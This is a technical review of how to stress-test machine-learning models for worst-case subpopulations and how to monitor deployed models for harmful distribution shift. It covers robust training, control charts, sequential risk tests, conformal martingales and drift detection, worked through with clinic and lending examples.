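In the example, the subsample should be chosen by age and testing, not by which patients the model got wrong. The worst half that can be chosen this way has an average loss of 0.30. The model is wrong about 18.75% of patients, so a half that contained all of them would have an average loss of 0.1875/0.5 = 0.375, but nobody could have picked out that half by age and testing.

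The tester instead fits a second model to predict the first model's loss from W and Z. The simple "plug-in" estimate is the average of the highest predicted losses. It can be too low, because flexible models smooth their predictions and may flatten a small area of very high loss. It can also be too high, because selecting the highest predictions favours cases whose predicted loss came out too high by chance.

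The remedy is to compare the second model's predictions with actual losses on data that it has not seen. If the selected half has a predicted loss of 0.26 and an actual loss of 0.30, the tester adds the difference of 0.04. Subbaswamy and colleagues split the data into several parts, fit the second model on all but one, apply the correction to the remaining part, and repeat until every part has had its turn. Each case then contributes

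η + (1/p) × max(μ̂ − η, 0) + (1/p) × s × (loss − μ̂)

and the estimate is the average over all cases. Here μ̂ is the predicted loss, η is the cut-off above which a case enters the subsample, and s is 1 for selected cases and 0 for the rest. When Z is fixed, each value of Z has its own cut-off. The first two terms are the plug-in estimate and the third is the correction.

Li and colleagues, who were working on a similar method at the same time, say that this estimator is not properly debiased. They argue that the formula does not correct for errors in the cut-off η, which is also an estimate, and that the proof contains mistakes. Their own version recalculates the cut-off on the held-out data. The practical difference may be small, because the correct cut-off minimises the first two terms, and a small error near a minimum hardly changes the result. Li and colleagues' method cannot hold some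 variables fixed, so it could produce the 0.30 in the example but not the 0.25.

Both methods need a lot of data when the proportion p is small. The margin of error widens quickly as p falls, and smoothing becomes more likely to hide the worst cases. With only a few thousand cases, a result for the worst 1% is mostly noise.

### An experiment with sepsis records

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried their method on a model that diagnoses sepsis from 17 inputs. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, and the team set aside 10,000 patients for the stress test. They held the patients' demographics and sepsis status constant and let the decision to order a laboratory test vary.

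The team could check the result against a second hospital, Hospital B, which had similar patients and a similar rate of sepsis but ordered the test for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at Hospital A. As the team reduced the proportion of Hospital A's patients included in the worst-case subsample, the subsample's testing rate rose, reaching 23% when the proportion was 39%. If the method worked, the model should have been at least as accurate at Hospital B as on that subsample. Its accuracy at Hospital B was about the same as on the subsample and lower than at Hospital A.

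This is good evidence that the method can anticipate a real change, but it comes from a single comparison between two hospitals in one network. High accuracy is also easy to achieve here, because only 2.1% of Hospital A's patients had sepsis.

In the smallest subsamples, whether a patient got the test had little to do with whether they had sepsis. The team concluded that the model would do worse in hospitals that test widely than in those that test selectively, and suggested that developers put findings like this on a "warning label". However, doubling the testing rate reduced accuracy only slightly, and the model beat qSOFA, a simple and established warning score, on every subsample the team examined.

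### Certificates for groups of a given size

The tester has to choose a proportion, and often no value is obviously right. Li and colleagues suggest looking at groups the deployer already cares about. In their warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 and over made up 5% of all patients, so a test at 5% covers every group of that size, including ones nobody has named.

Li and colleagues also offer a way to avoid choosing the proportion in advance. The tester sets the highest acceptable average loss, then finds the smallest proportion at which the worst-case subsample still meets that limit. Li and colleagues call this proportion a certificate of robustness. Every subpopulation of at least that size, defined by the chosen attributes, has an acceptable average loss. A smaller proportion is better because the guarantee then covers smaller subpopulations.

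In the four-group example, with nothing held fixed, the worst-case loss rises as the subsample shrinks.

| Share of patients in the subsample | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.19 |
| 75% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.40 |

If the hospital accepts a loss of up to 0.25, the certificate is two-thirds, which is poor because the model could fail a group that makes up more than half of the patients. If the hospital accepts 0.35, the certificate improves to one-third for the same model. A certificate therefore means little unless the deployer can justify the loss limit it is based on.

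Li and colleagues compared four methods of predicting warfarin doses for 4,788 patients. A linear model did about as well as the more complicated ones, both on average and in the worst 5%, which is a reason to prefer it. But in that worst 5%, the prediction loss was as much as six times the average for all patients.

They also tested whether worst-case results could help a buyer choose between models with similar accuracy. Four models classified the use of land or buildings in satellite images into 62 categories. All four were about 60% accurate on images taken up to 2013.

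| Model | Average loss, up to 2013 | Accuracy, up to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, standard training | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, trained for invariance | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

A buyer who chose by average loss would have picked the DenseNet trained for invariance, which had the lowest accuracy on the later images. The CLIP model came out ahead in the worst-case test, which used only the older images, and its lead grew as the subpopulation got smaller. It then did best on the later images, including those from Africa. The researchers had included the CLIP model because earlier work had found it to be robust, so this was not a blind trial. The model's accuracy on the images from Africa was still 23 points lower than on the older images.

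### Models with equal scores

The satellite models differed in design, but the same thing can happen with models trained by an identical procedure. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. The model a developer gets depends on seemingly unimportant choices, such as the random numbers that set the starting point.

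Two versions of a model can fit the same early data equally well and still make very different predictions. In a standard epidemic model, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early data reveal only the growth rate. If cases grow at a rate of 0.1 a day, β could be 0.3 with an infectious period of 5 days, or 0.15 with a period of 20 days. In the first case, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second, about 30%.

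D'Amour and colleagues used real genetic data to build 1,000 models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a developer has to choose one to represent each cluster, and these choices differed between the models. The models did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their performance varied far more on people classed as non-British in the study. A model's score in one population was only weakly correlated with its score in the other (the rank correlation was 0.14).

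The team also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The copies differed more on images from a camera type that was not in the training data than on the standard test. Two copies that were almost equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. Although only 287 images came from that camera, the extra variation was larger than chance would easily explain. The evidence from ten copies of a skin-disease model was weaker. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but this looked like more than noise for only one type.

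Underspecification, in which some equally good models handle new conditions and others do not, differs from a fault in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite an example of such a fault, a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. The ink does help to predict cancer in those photographs, so any model that learns well from them will tend to use it, and retraining will not help. When the problem is underspecification, a developer can train several models, stress-test each and keep the best, possibly without losing any ordinary accuracy.

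A stress test also applies only to one fitted model, not to the procedure that produced it. If a lender refits its model every year, last year's stress test may not hold for the new one. Most of D'Amour and colleagues' examples are large neural networks, and a credit model with ten inputs leaves less room for differences between fits. Linear models can still differ, though, as the genetic models did, and inputs that largely duplicate each other, such as two measures of debt, create the same kind of ambiguity.

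### What stress tests miss

Searching for the worst-case subsample can change how often events appear in the data, but it cannot add events that never happened. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department, so emergency records cannot be used to test how a model would perform in intensive care. Similarly, a lender's file from 2019 contains no borrowers whose repayments the government has paused.

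The worst case also depends on what the tester measures. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) studies models that help to allocate scarce resources, such as places on a job-training scheme. One of its examples is an emergency department with a limited supply of a treatment and two kinds of patient. Outcomes for the first kind are hard to predict, but these patients almost never need the treatment. Outcomes for the second kind are easier to predict, but their need for the treatment varies a lot. The department's difficult days are those with many patients of the second kind, when small errors determine who goes without. A tester looking for the lowest accuracy would instead fill the subsample with the first kind, for whom a wrong prediction does little harm because so few of them need the treatment.

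Ren and colleagues search for the shift that most harms the final decisions. They score whole groups of people together, since whether one person gets a place depends on who else has applied. They also let the groups change, because patients who arrive on the same day tend to have similar illnesses. They compare different measures on US census data, treating each state as a group.

In one test, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and a programme gave a fixed number of places to the people with the highest scores. The researchers found the shift that was worst for accuracy and measured how much it harmed the allocation. On average, it did only 14% as much harm as the shift that was worst for the allocation, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have thought the programme far safer than it was. The gap was smaller in some of the study's other comparisons, but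 the worst shift for one measure was generally not the worst for another. The search for the worst shift is also approximate. In small trials it usually found at least 80% of the harm that a standard solver found, so the true worst case may be somewhat worse than the reported one.

An average score can also hide failures in rare cases, because it gives every case and every error the same weight. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that if a self-driving car misidentifies a pedestrian, that counts as one error, just as misidentifying a can on the street does. They recommend that developers write individual test cases, decide in advance how serious it would be to fail each one, and publish the results. They also recommend testing the whole system, since a model that works alone may fail when connected to other software.

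The car lender could draw the list from known faults in credit reports, such as a credit bureau wrongly marking an applicant as dead or mixing up two people's debts in one file. The lender would check that such applications go to a loan officer and are not refused automatically. A search for a worst-case subsample would not find these people, because the data do not show which records are wrong.

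### Does training for robustness help?

A developer who finds a weakness can try to correct it through training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases, so good results in a large group can offset failures in a small one. Robust training usually prevents this by minimising the loss in the worst group or the worst part of the data.

In the broadest comparison, *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. In the most realistic setting, where the developer does not know which group each case belongs to, ordinary training averaged 59.9% accuracy in the worst group. The best algorithm reached 66.2%, but several did worse than ordinary training. One of those, which minimises the loss on the worst-case part of the data, reached 57.8%. The stress test measures that same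 loss, which suggests that a measure can be useful for testing a model without being a good target for training it.

Yang and colleagues retrained only the last stage of each model, giving equal weight to each group or outcome, and compared the result with ordinary training. How much this helped depended on the type of shift.

| Problem in the training data | Change in worst-group accuracy (points) |
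|---|---|
| One outcome is much rarer than another | +11.9 |
| A misleading feature goes along with the outcome | +8.1 |
| Some kinds of people are rare | 0.0 |
| Some kinds of people are missing altogether | −0.4 |

Robust training did not help people who were absent from the data, and stress tests cannot show how a model performs for them either. Rebalancing the earlier stages of the model improved performance for rare groups by about one point.

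How the developer chose the final model mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On six of the datasets, the version with the best overall accuracy had a worst-group accuracy averaging 15 points below that of the best version available. Choosing the version that was most accurate on its worst-predicted outcome narrowed that gap to less than two points and required no information about groups. On several datasets, however, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, meaning that their least reliable kind of prediction was wrong more often. In medicine, that could mean more false alarms.

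None of those 12 datasets is a table of loan or benefit applications. For data of that kind, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) reports much larger gains. A tabular foundation model has already been trained on many other tables, and predicts a new case by comparing it with labelled examples from the user's own data. In a simulation, the model compared people from small groups mostly with people from other groups. Typically, only 23% of its attention went to examples from their own group. Kim and colleagues retrained the small component that directs this attention, about 0.02% of the model, to do well in the group where the model performs worst, and the share rose to 56%. Their method estimates the groups by clustering similar cases, so the user does not have to supply them.

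Accuracy in the worst group rose from an average of 47.9% to 72.6% across five standard datasets, and from 31% to 60% on the credit-card default dataset. But the groups combine a personal attribute with the outcome, so one group might be young borrowers who defaulted. A model that seldom predicts default will score badly on such a group however well it ranks people by risk. Part of the gain probably comes from predicting the rarer outcome more often, which corrects a problem that Yang and colleagues had already found to be fixable. A lender could get some of the same effect by lowering the threshold at which it predicts default. Either way, it would turn away more people who would have repaid.

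The gains were smaller on census income data, where the same method raised average worst-group accuracy across three states from 66.8% to 71.1%. Worst-group accuracy fell from 77% to 71% in Massachusetts, where it had been highest. In *Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning*, Ying, Gong and colleagues (2025) instead transform the inputs to make them less sensitive to shift, and they also report better results than earlier methods for tabular data.

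Theory gives a reason to expect mixed results. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives limits on the error of robust methods in a new environment. In these limits, a stronger robustness setting makes the model less sensitive to shift but also adds error. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the size of the shift. In the sepsis experiment, Subbaswamy and colleagues also tested a second model, trained to withstand changes in test ordering. It was significantly more accurate than the ordinary model only when the worst-case subsample contained a tenth of the patients or fewer. A hospital that expects its testing habits to change only moderately would gain little from switching.

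## How can a deployed model be monitored when true outcomes are known?

A deployer who learns the true outcome of every case soon after the prediction can measure the model's errors directly. It is harder to tell real deterioration from chance, because anyone who checks every week will eventually see a bad week even if nothing has changed. Control charts reduce this problem, and newer sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm however often the deployer checks. Setting either method to give fewer false alarms makes it slower to detect a real fault, and both are slowest for small groups of people.

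Suppose a clinic with 500 appointments a week uses a model to predict which patients will miss theirs. The clinic uses the predictions only to plan staffing, so they don't affect who turns up, and by the end of each day it knows which predictions were right. The model was wrong on 20% of 1,000 held-out appointments.

### What to track, and how much loss to accept

The error rate is the simplest measure, but it treats all mistakes alike. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide for laboratories, advises them to track the errors it lists as clinically important, outcomes in subgroups and, where appropriate, calibration.

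It also advises them to decide in advance which results should prompt a warning and which should stop the tool.

To check calibration, the clinic can add up the predicted probabilities for a week and compare the total with the number of missed appointments. If the probabilities add up to 60 and patients miss 90 appointments, the probabilities are too low on average. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so the clinic should also make this comparison separately for low, medium and high probabilities.

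Many deployers instead use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). By itself, the score is a poor guide to calibration. Suppose a lender gives every borrower a 5% chance of default, and the default rate rises from 5% to 8%. The Brier score rises from 0.0475 to 0.0745. It would still have risen to 0.0736 if the lender had correctly given everyone 8%, so nearly all of the rise comes from defaults being harder to predict at 8% than at 5%.

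The deployer then has to choose a tolerance, the amount of extra loss it will accept without an alarm. It can set this as an absolute increase (5 percentage points above the error rate before deployment), a relative increase (a quarter more errors than before) or a fixed limit (never more than 25% wrong). For the clinic, all three give a limit of 25%. For a model that is wrong 2% of the time, an absolute tolerance of 5 points would let the error rate more than triple, so a relative one makes more sense. The right tolerance depends on how much harm an error does and how much time and money it takes to investigate an alarm, so it can't be determined by statistics alone.

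### Why repeated checks mislead

An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the deployer runs it once. If the clinic tests each week's new appointments separately for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^52 = 93%

even if the model has not changed at all. Testing all the data so far, instead of only the latest week's, makes the results overlap and slows the build-up of false alarms, but does not stop it.

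*Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) measured false alarms in a system where one AI model grades another's answers. A common way to check the grader, repeating a test at the 5% significance level on recent cases after every new observation, raised an alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. In streams where the grader did change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests. With 52 weekly tests and a permitted rate of 5%, each test gets about 0.1%. A week's error rate must then be 3.1 standard deviations above normal to raise an alarm, compared with 1.6 for a single test. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports that in daily checks over 30 days, the correction greatly reduced falsealarms but made the detectors less sensitive. The deployer must also know in advance how many tests it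 will run. If monitoring has no end date, each test must get a smaller share than the last, so later tests can detect only very large changes.

### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to tell ordinary variation from a change that needs investigating. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposed using them for AI in hospitals. The deployer plots a measure such as the weekly error rate, draws a centre line at its normal value, and usually sets limits three standard deviations above and below that line. The clinic's limits would be 14.6% and 25.4%. A clinic with 50 appointments a week would need wider limits, of about 3% and 37%, because error rates vary more in small samples.

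If the measure follows a normal distribution, about one point in 370 from a stable process falls outside the limits, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. A chart with one point a week therefore gives a false alarm every seven years on average, and has a 13% chance of giving at least one within a year. With one point a day, that chance rises to 63%. A hospital that keeps 20 weekly charts should expect nearly three false alarms a year.

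A basic control chart is slow to reveal small, lasting changes because it treats each point separately. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which the average rises from 50 to 56.6 after the seventh measurement, with a standard deviation of 5. Even with extra rules about runs of points on one side of the centre line, the chart gives no signal until the 14th measurement. A cumulative-sum chart adds up the deviations from the centre line, so several small excesses can together cause an alarm. It is more sensitive without the additional false alarms that the extra rules cause.

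Hospitals already use these charts. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* covers 3,035 emergency visits during which researchers monitored a model that predicts blood culture results. The model's monthly AUC, Brier score and other performance measures stayed within their limits. The share of patients admitted to hospital fell outside its limits, so the patients had changed without any detectable loss of performance. However, with so few visits a month, the charts could have missed a modest loss.

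Control charts compare a model's error rate with its past rate, not with the highest rate the deployer would accept. For a model with a 20% error rate and 50,000 cases a week, the control limits would be only about half a percentage point above and below 20%, and the deployer would get alarms about changes too small to matter.

### Sequential tests

A sequential test lets the deployer look after every case and still limits the chance of ever getting a false alarm. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that the model has become too inaccurate. The gambler starts with $1, and after each case multiplies the money by

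1 + λ × (loss − limit)

where the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the outcome is known. With a limit of 25% and λ = 1, the money grows by a factor of 1.75 after each wrong prediction and shrinks by a factor of 0.75 after each right one. If exactly 25% of predictions are wrong, the average factor is 0.25 × 1.75 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 1, so the gambler makes no profit on average. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The deployer can therefore raise an alarm at $20 and have at most a 5% chance of a false one, even if it monitors the model forever.

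The clinic's limit of 25% rests on an error rate of 20%, which is itself only an estimate from 1,000 appointments. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, take account of this uncertainty too. They call the model's average loss its risk. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1, a tolerance and an acceptable false-alarm probability, such as 5%. Split the 5% between the two bounds that follow.
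2. Before deployment, use held-out cases to calculate an upper bound on the risk.
3. During use, calculate a lower bound on the average risk so far, and update it as outcomes arrive. This bound must hold at all times at once.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the risk has not risen by more than the tolerance, a false alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds is wrong. Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

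For the clinic, the simplest upper bound (from Hoeffding's inequality) is

0.20 + √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 1,000)) = 0.243

Adding the tolerance of 0.05 gives an alarm threshold of 29.3%. The lower bound is the error rate in use minus a margin. One formula that Podkopaev and Ramdas give for the margin after t cases is

(ln(1/0.025) + Σ λᵢ²/8) / Σ λᵢ, where λᵢ is the smaller of 1 and √(8 ln(1/0.025) / (i × ln(i + 1)))

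The error rate is a weighted average over cases 1 to t, where λᵢ is the weight of case i. Suppose the clinic changes its booking system and the model is now wrong 36% of the time.

| Outcomes seen | Margin (percentage points) | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10.5 | 25.5% |
| 500 | 8.0 | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 29.9% |
| 2,000 | 4.7 | 31.3% |

The lower bound passes 29.3% after about 800 appointments, so the clinic gets its alarm in the second week.

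A rise to 28% would also exceed the clinic's limit of 25%, but this monitor would probably never detect it, because the lower bound would approach 28% and stay below the threshold of 29.3% no matter how long the clinic waited. The clinic can fix this by testing the model on more appointments before deployment. With 10,000 held-out appointments, the uncertainty in the first bound falls from 4.3 points to 1.4, and the threshold falls to 26.4%. Using bounds that account for how much the losses vary also reduces the uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas used such bounds in a simulation with 1,000 held-out cases and got an uncertainty of about 2.5 points.

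### Harmful and harmless shifts

Because the test measures loss, a harmless shift in the data should not set it off. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried it on a model that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They blurred some images, drew zigzags across others and moved the digits in others. Only the images with moved digits consistently set off the alarm, although moving the digits is arguably the least disruptive of the three changes to a human reader. In a second experiment, they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

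The test is weaker when a model fails after performing well for a long time, because it tracks the average risk since deployment. Suppose the clinic's model is wrong 20% of the time for 5,000 appointments and 40% of the time after that. The average reaches 29.3% only after about 4,300 more appointments, almost nine weeks later, and the margin delays the alarm further.

In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) use the gambler's test to monitor the current risk instead of the average since deployment. A long period of good performance still slows detection, because new evidence must outweigh the evidence from that period. Basing the bet size only on recent cases makes the test react faster, but they warn that it also makes misleading runs of cases more likely to cause a false alarm. Unlike Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, theirs does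 not require cases to be independent, which matters for a clinic where one snowstorm can keep dozens of patients at home.

A deployer can also start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of these tests does. This replaces the guarantee that a false alarm will probably never happen with a guarantee about the average time until the first one. Even the first guarantee, which is stronger, covers only the period up to an alarm. *What Changed?* (2026) points out that a deployer who restarts the monitor after each alarm has to divide the false-alarm allowance among the restarts.

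### Conformal martingales

A conformal martingale uses the same gambling idea to test whether anything has changed, without first estimating the risk. After each case, the monitor ranks the model's error by size among all the errors so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. If large errors become more common, new errors will tend to rank near the top, and a gambler who bets on high ranks will make money.

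The drawback is that this test has no tolerance for harmless change. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that conformal martingales behaved similarly under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. The martingales also often missed a change that came at the start, before they had normal cases for comparison.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces unnecessary alarms by weighting earlier cases. If a hospital starts to see more young patients, the monitor gives more weight to earlier errors on young patients, so a mild covariate shift no longer looks like a fault. An alarm then suggests either that the link between inputs and outcomes has changed or that the new patients are too unlike the old ones for weighting to work. In a test on medical survey data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift after 500 cases. The ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms, but the weighted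 one did not.

Prinster and colleagues also compared the number of cases needed to detect a harmful concept shift by their method and by Podkopaev and Ramdas's method at zero tolerance. The first comparison limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and the second required an average of at least 20,000 cases before a false alarm.

| Data | WATCH, 1% | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% | WATCH, 20,000 cases | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 20,000 cases |
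|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to almost five times as fast under the strict guarantee, but lost most of that advantage under the looser one. The strict guarantee therefore makes Podkopaev and Ramdas's method much slower, but the looser one may not suit a busy deployer, since a clinic with 500 appointments a week reaches 20,000 cases in only 40 weeks. The two methods also test for different things, since WATCH can respond to a change that leaves the model's performance within the deployer's tolerance. The unweighted version of WATCH was about as fast, so the weights' main benefit is fewer needless alarms. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their main theorem, which had omitted a necessary assumption, but the correction does not affect these experiments.

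### Speed against false alarms

The gambler's test shows how much longer a deployer must wait to detect a change in exchange for fewer false alarms. The table gives the approximate number of cases needed to detect that the clinic's error rate has risen above 25%, if the gambler happens to choose the best bet from the moment of the change.

| New error rate | Cases needed, 5% false-alarm chance | Cases needed, 1% false-alarm chance |
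|---|---|---|
| 30% | 470 | 720 |
| 35% | 120 | 190 |
| 40% | 55 | 85 |

Cutting the false-alarm chance from 5% to 1% makes detection take about 50% longer. The size of the fault matters much more. An error rate 10 points above the limit takes about a quarter as many cases to detect as one 5 points above it. A real monitor is slower than this because it has to estimate the right bet as outcomes arrive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with one known outcome at each step. The risk passed its limit at step 600, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method raised the alarm at about step 800. Adding estimated outcomes for other cases brought the alarm forward to about step 760.

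Some detectors without a lasting guarantee do well in tests. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) compared a new sequential monitor for calibration with seven standard detectors on simulated data. The new monitor gave a false alarm in 3.8% of runs and took an average of 77 cases to detect an abrupt change. ADWIN, which compares recent cases with older ones, gave a false alarm in 0.9% of runs and took 27 cases. But Farran measured ADWIN's false alarms over only 2,500 stable cases, and they could build up over a longer period. When the change began in a small part of the data and spread, Farran's monitor took 1,919 cases to detect it and ADWIN took 115.

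Other detectors depend heavily on their settings. Page–Hinkley, a cumulative-sum method, gave false alarms in 99.6% of Farran's runs with its default settings. After Yitao Li adjusted the method until its false alarms were acceptable, it detected a real change only 8% of the time.

All of these delays come from simulations or existing datasets. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that describe a monitoring method or tool. Only nine had evaluated it in live use, and 45 had no formal evaluation.

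### Small groups

A monitor takes longer to detect a fault that affects only a small group, because the group has fewer cases each week. Suppose the clinic divides its patients into 20 equal groups, each with 25 appointments a week. The gambler's test needs about 120 cases to detect a rise in the error rate to 35%, so it detects a rise across the whole clinic in less than two days, but a rise in only one group takes about five weeks. If the error rate in that group rises to only 30%, detection takes nearly 19 weeks.

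Monitoring 20 groups also creates 20 chances of a false alarm. To keep the total chance at 5%, the clinic can raise the alarm level for each group from $20 to $400, which doubles the delays to about 10 and 37 weeks. It could also split the 5% unequally, giving a larger share to the patients whom errors would harm most.

The clinic can't avoid the problem by monitoring only the overall error rate. If one group's error rate doubles from 20% to 40%, the overall rate rises by one point to 21%, which is well within the tolerance. Yitao Li found the same thing when the quality of an AI product's answers fell slightly on one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the fall, while one that tracked each topic separately did, though both checked the same share of answers.

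Sensitivity takes even longer to monitor, because only positive cases count towards it. If patients miss one appointment in ten, a group with 25 appointments a week has two or three positive cases a week, and the clinic would need most of a year to collect 120.

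## What can be monitored when outcomes are late, missing or changed by the model?

A deployer can monitor the model's inputs and predictions, use them to estimate its accuracy, or collect some of the true outcomes. Monitoring the inputs is easy, but they are a poor guide to accuracy. Estimates made without outcomes are reliable only if the deployer knows what kind of change has occurred, so even a small random sample of true outcomes is very valuable. If people act on the predictions, the deployer also has to work out what would have happened if they had not acted.

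The car lender learns some outcomes late and never learns others, whereas the clinic knew by evening which of its predictions were right. When a hospital treats the patients its model flags, it changes the outcomes the model predicted.

### Drift detection

Late outcomes are common. Fraud may come to light only when a customer disputes a payment, and a company can confirm that a subscriber has left only after a period of inactivity (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). Until outcomes arrive, most deployers rely on drift detection, which looks for changes in the model's inputs or outputs without measuring its errors.

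The usual tool is a two-sample test, which checks whether two batches of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. Suppose the car lender compares 500 recent applications with 500 from its training data. For each input, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the batches in the share of applicants below any given value. If 30% of the old applicants and 42% of the new ones earned less than $40,000, and the gap is no wider at any other income, the test statistic is 0.12. The lender has ten inputs, so it applies the Bonferroni correction to keep the total chance of a false alarm at no more than 5%. This sets the alarm threshold at about 0.11, so the change in incomes triggers an alarm.

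With 50,000 applications in each batch, the alarm level falls to 0.011. A large lender would therefore get an alarm if the share of applicants below some income moved by just over one percentage point, a change that may not affect the model.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of running such tests on altered images. The best method overall tested for changes in the probabilities that the model assigned to each answer, rather than in the images themselves. It detected 47% of the shifts when given 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. It detected 54% of large shifts with only 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small ones.

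Some of the shifts the tests found were harmless. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the tests raised an alarm for the original training and test sets, which most people assume to be alike. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set, but this made no difference to the model's accuracy.

### Why drift is a weak guide to accuracy

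Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, compared drift detection with a direct measure of error for models that estimate how a radio signal becomes distorted on its way to a base station. They simulated many radio environments and set each monitor to flag 5% of time windows under normal conditions. The input-drift detector flagged 43% of windows in one environment where the model still worked well, but only 13% in another where the model's errors had grown severely.

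The table gives the results across all conditions. A window counts as harmful if the model's error was at least 1.5 times its normal level, and as harmless if it was at most 1.2 times that level.

| What the monitor tracked | Harmful windows flagged | Harmless windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Error on signals hidden from the model | 82% | 9% |
| Drift in the model's internal activity | 58% | 34% |
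| Drift in the inputs | 38% | 31% |

Averaging over five windows improved the error monitor, which then flagged 96% of harmful windows and 8% of harmless ones. The same averaging made the drift detectors raise more needless alarms, flagging 60% of harmless windows when they monitored internal activity and 53% when they monitored inputs. More data helps a drift detector identify change more reliably, but doesn't help it distinguish changes that matter from those that don't.

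The error monitor relied on immediately known answers, which few deployers have. Phones regularly send "pilot" signals whose content the base station already knows, so the team could hide some of them from the model and check how well it reconstructed them. On the day of an application, for example, a lender doesn't know whether the loan will be repaid. All the results come from simulations, and the exact rates would differ for credit or medicine.

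A drift detector that uses only inputs and predictions cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes if the inputs themselves look the same as before. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) created extreme concept shifts of this kind in ten tabular datasets. On nine of them, the detector did no better than when nothing had changed, although the model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. Shifts in how common each outcome was barely affected accuracy, yet the detector picked them up wherever they substantially changed the inputs. Real concept shifts are usually milder, and other inputs may change at the same time, which could help reveal them. But Liu and colleagues found that concept shift was the main kind of shift in most of their tabular comparisons, so a lender or benefits agency should not take the absence of a drift alarm as evidence that its model is still accurate.

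In 2020, Klaise and colleagues listed the link between drift measures and model performance as one of the main open research topics in monitoring. In 2026, Leest and colleagues still described the correlation as weak. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) found that automatically updating a model after each drift alarm helped when drift was severe, but that when drift was mild, the harm from false alarms and needless updates often outweighed the benefit.

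Drift detection is still useful for finding faults in the data. If a supplier's file fails to load and every applicant's length of employment becomes zero, a drift detector will flag the change at once, long before any borrower defaults.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A more ambitious approach is to estimate accuracy itself. The simplest method uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. If a well-calibrated model is 90% confident on average, about 90% of its answers should be right. But calibration often gets worse under distribution shift. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that average confidence tended to exceed accuracy on new data, and proposed using the fall in average confidence to estimate the fall in accuracy.

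Later methods adjust the confidence further, with mixed success. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that, in one comparison on distorted photographs, unadjusted confidence gave estimates off by an average of 40 percentage points. The best methods, which made a separate adjustment for each type of object, were still off by 8.5 points. An error of that size could easily hide the 5-point loss the clinic had set as its tolerance.

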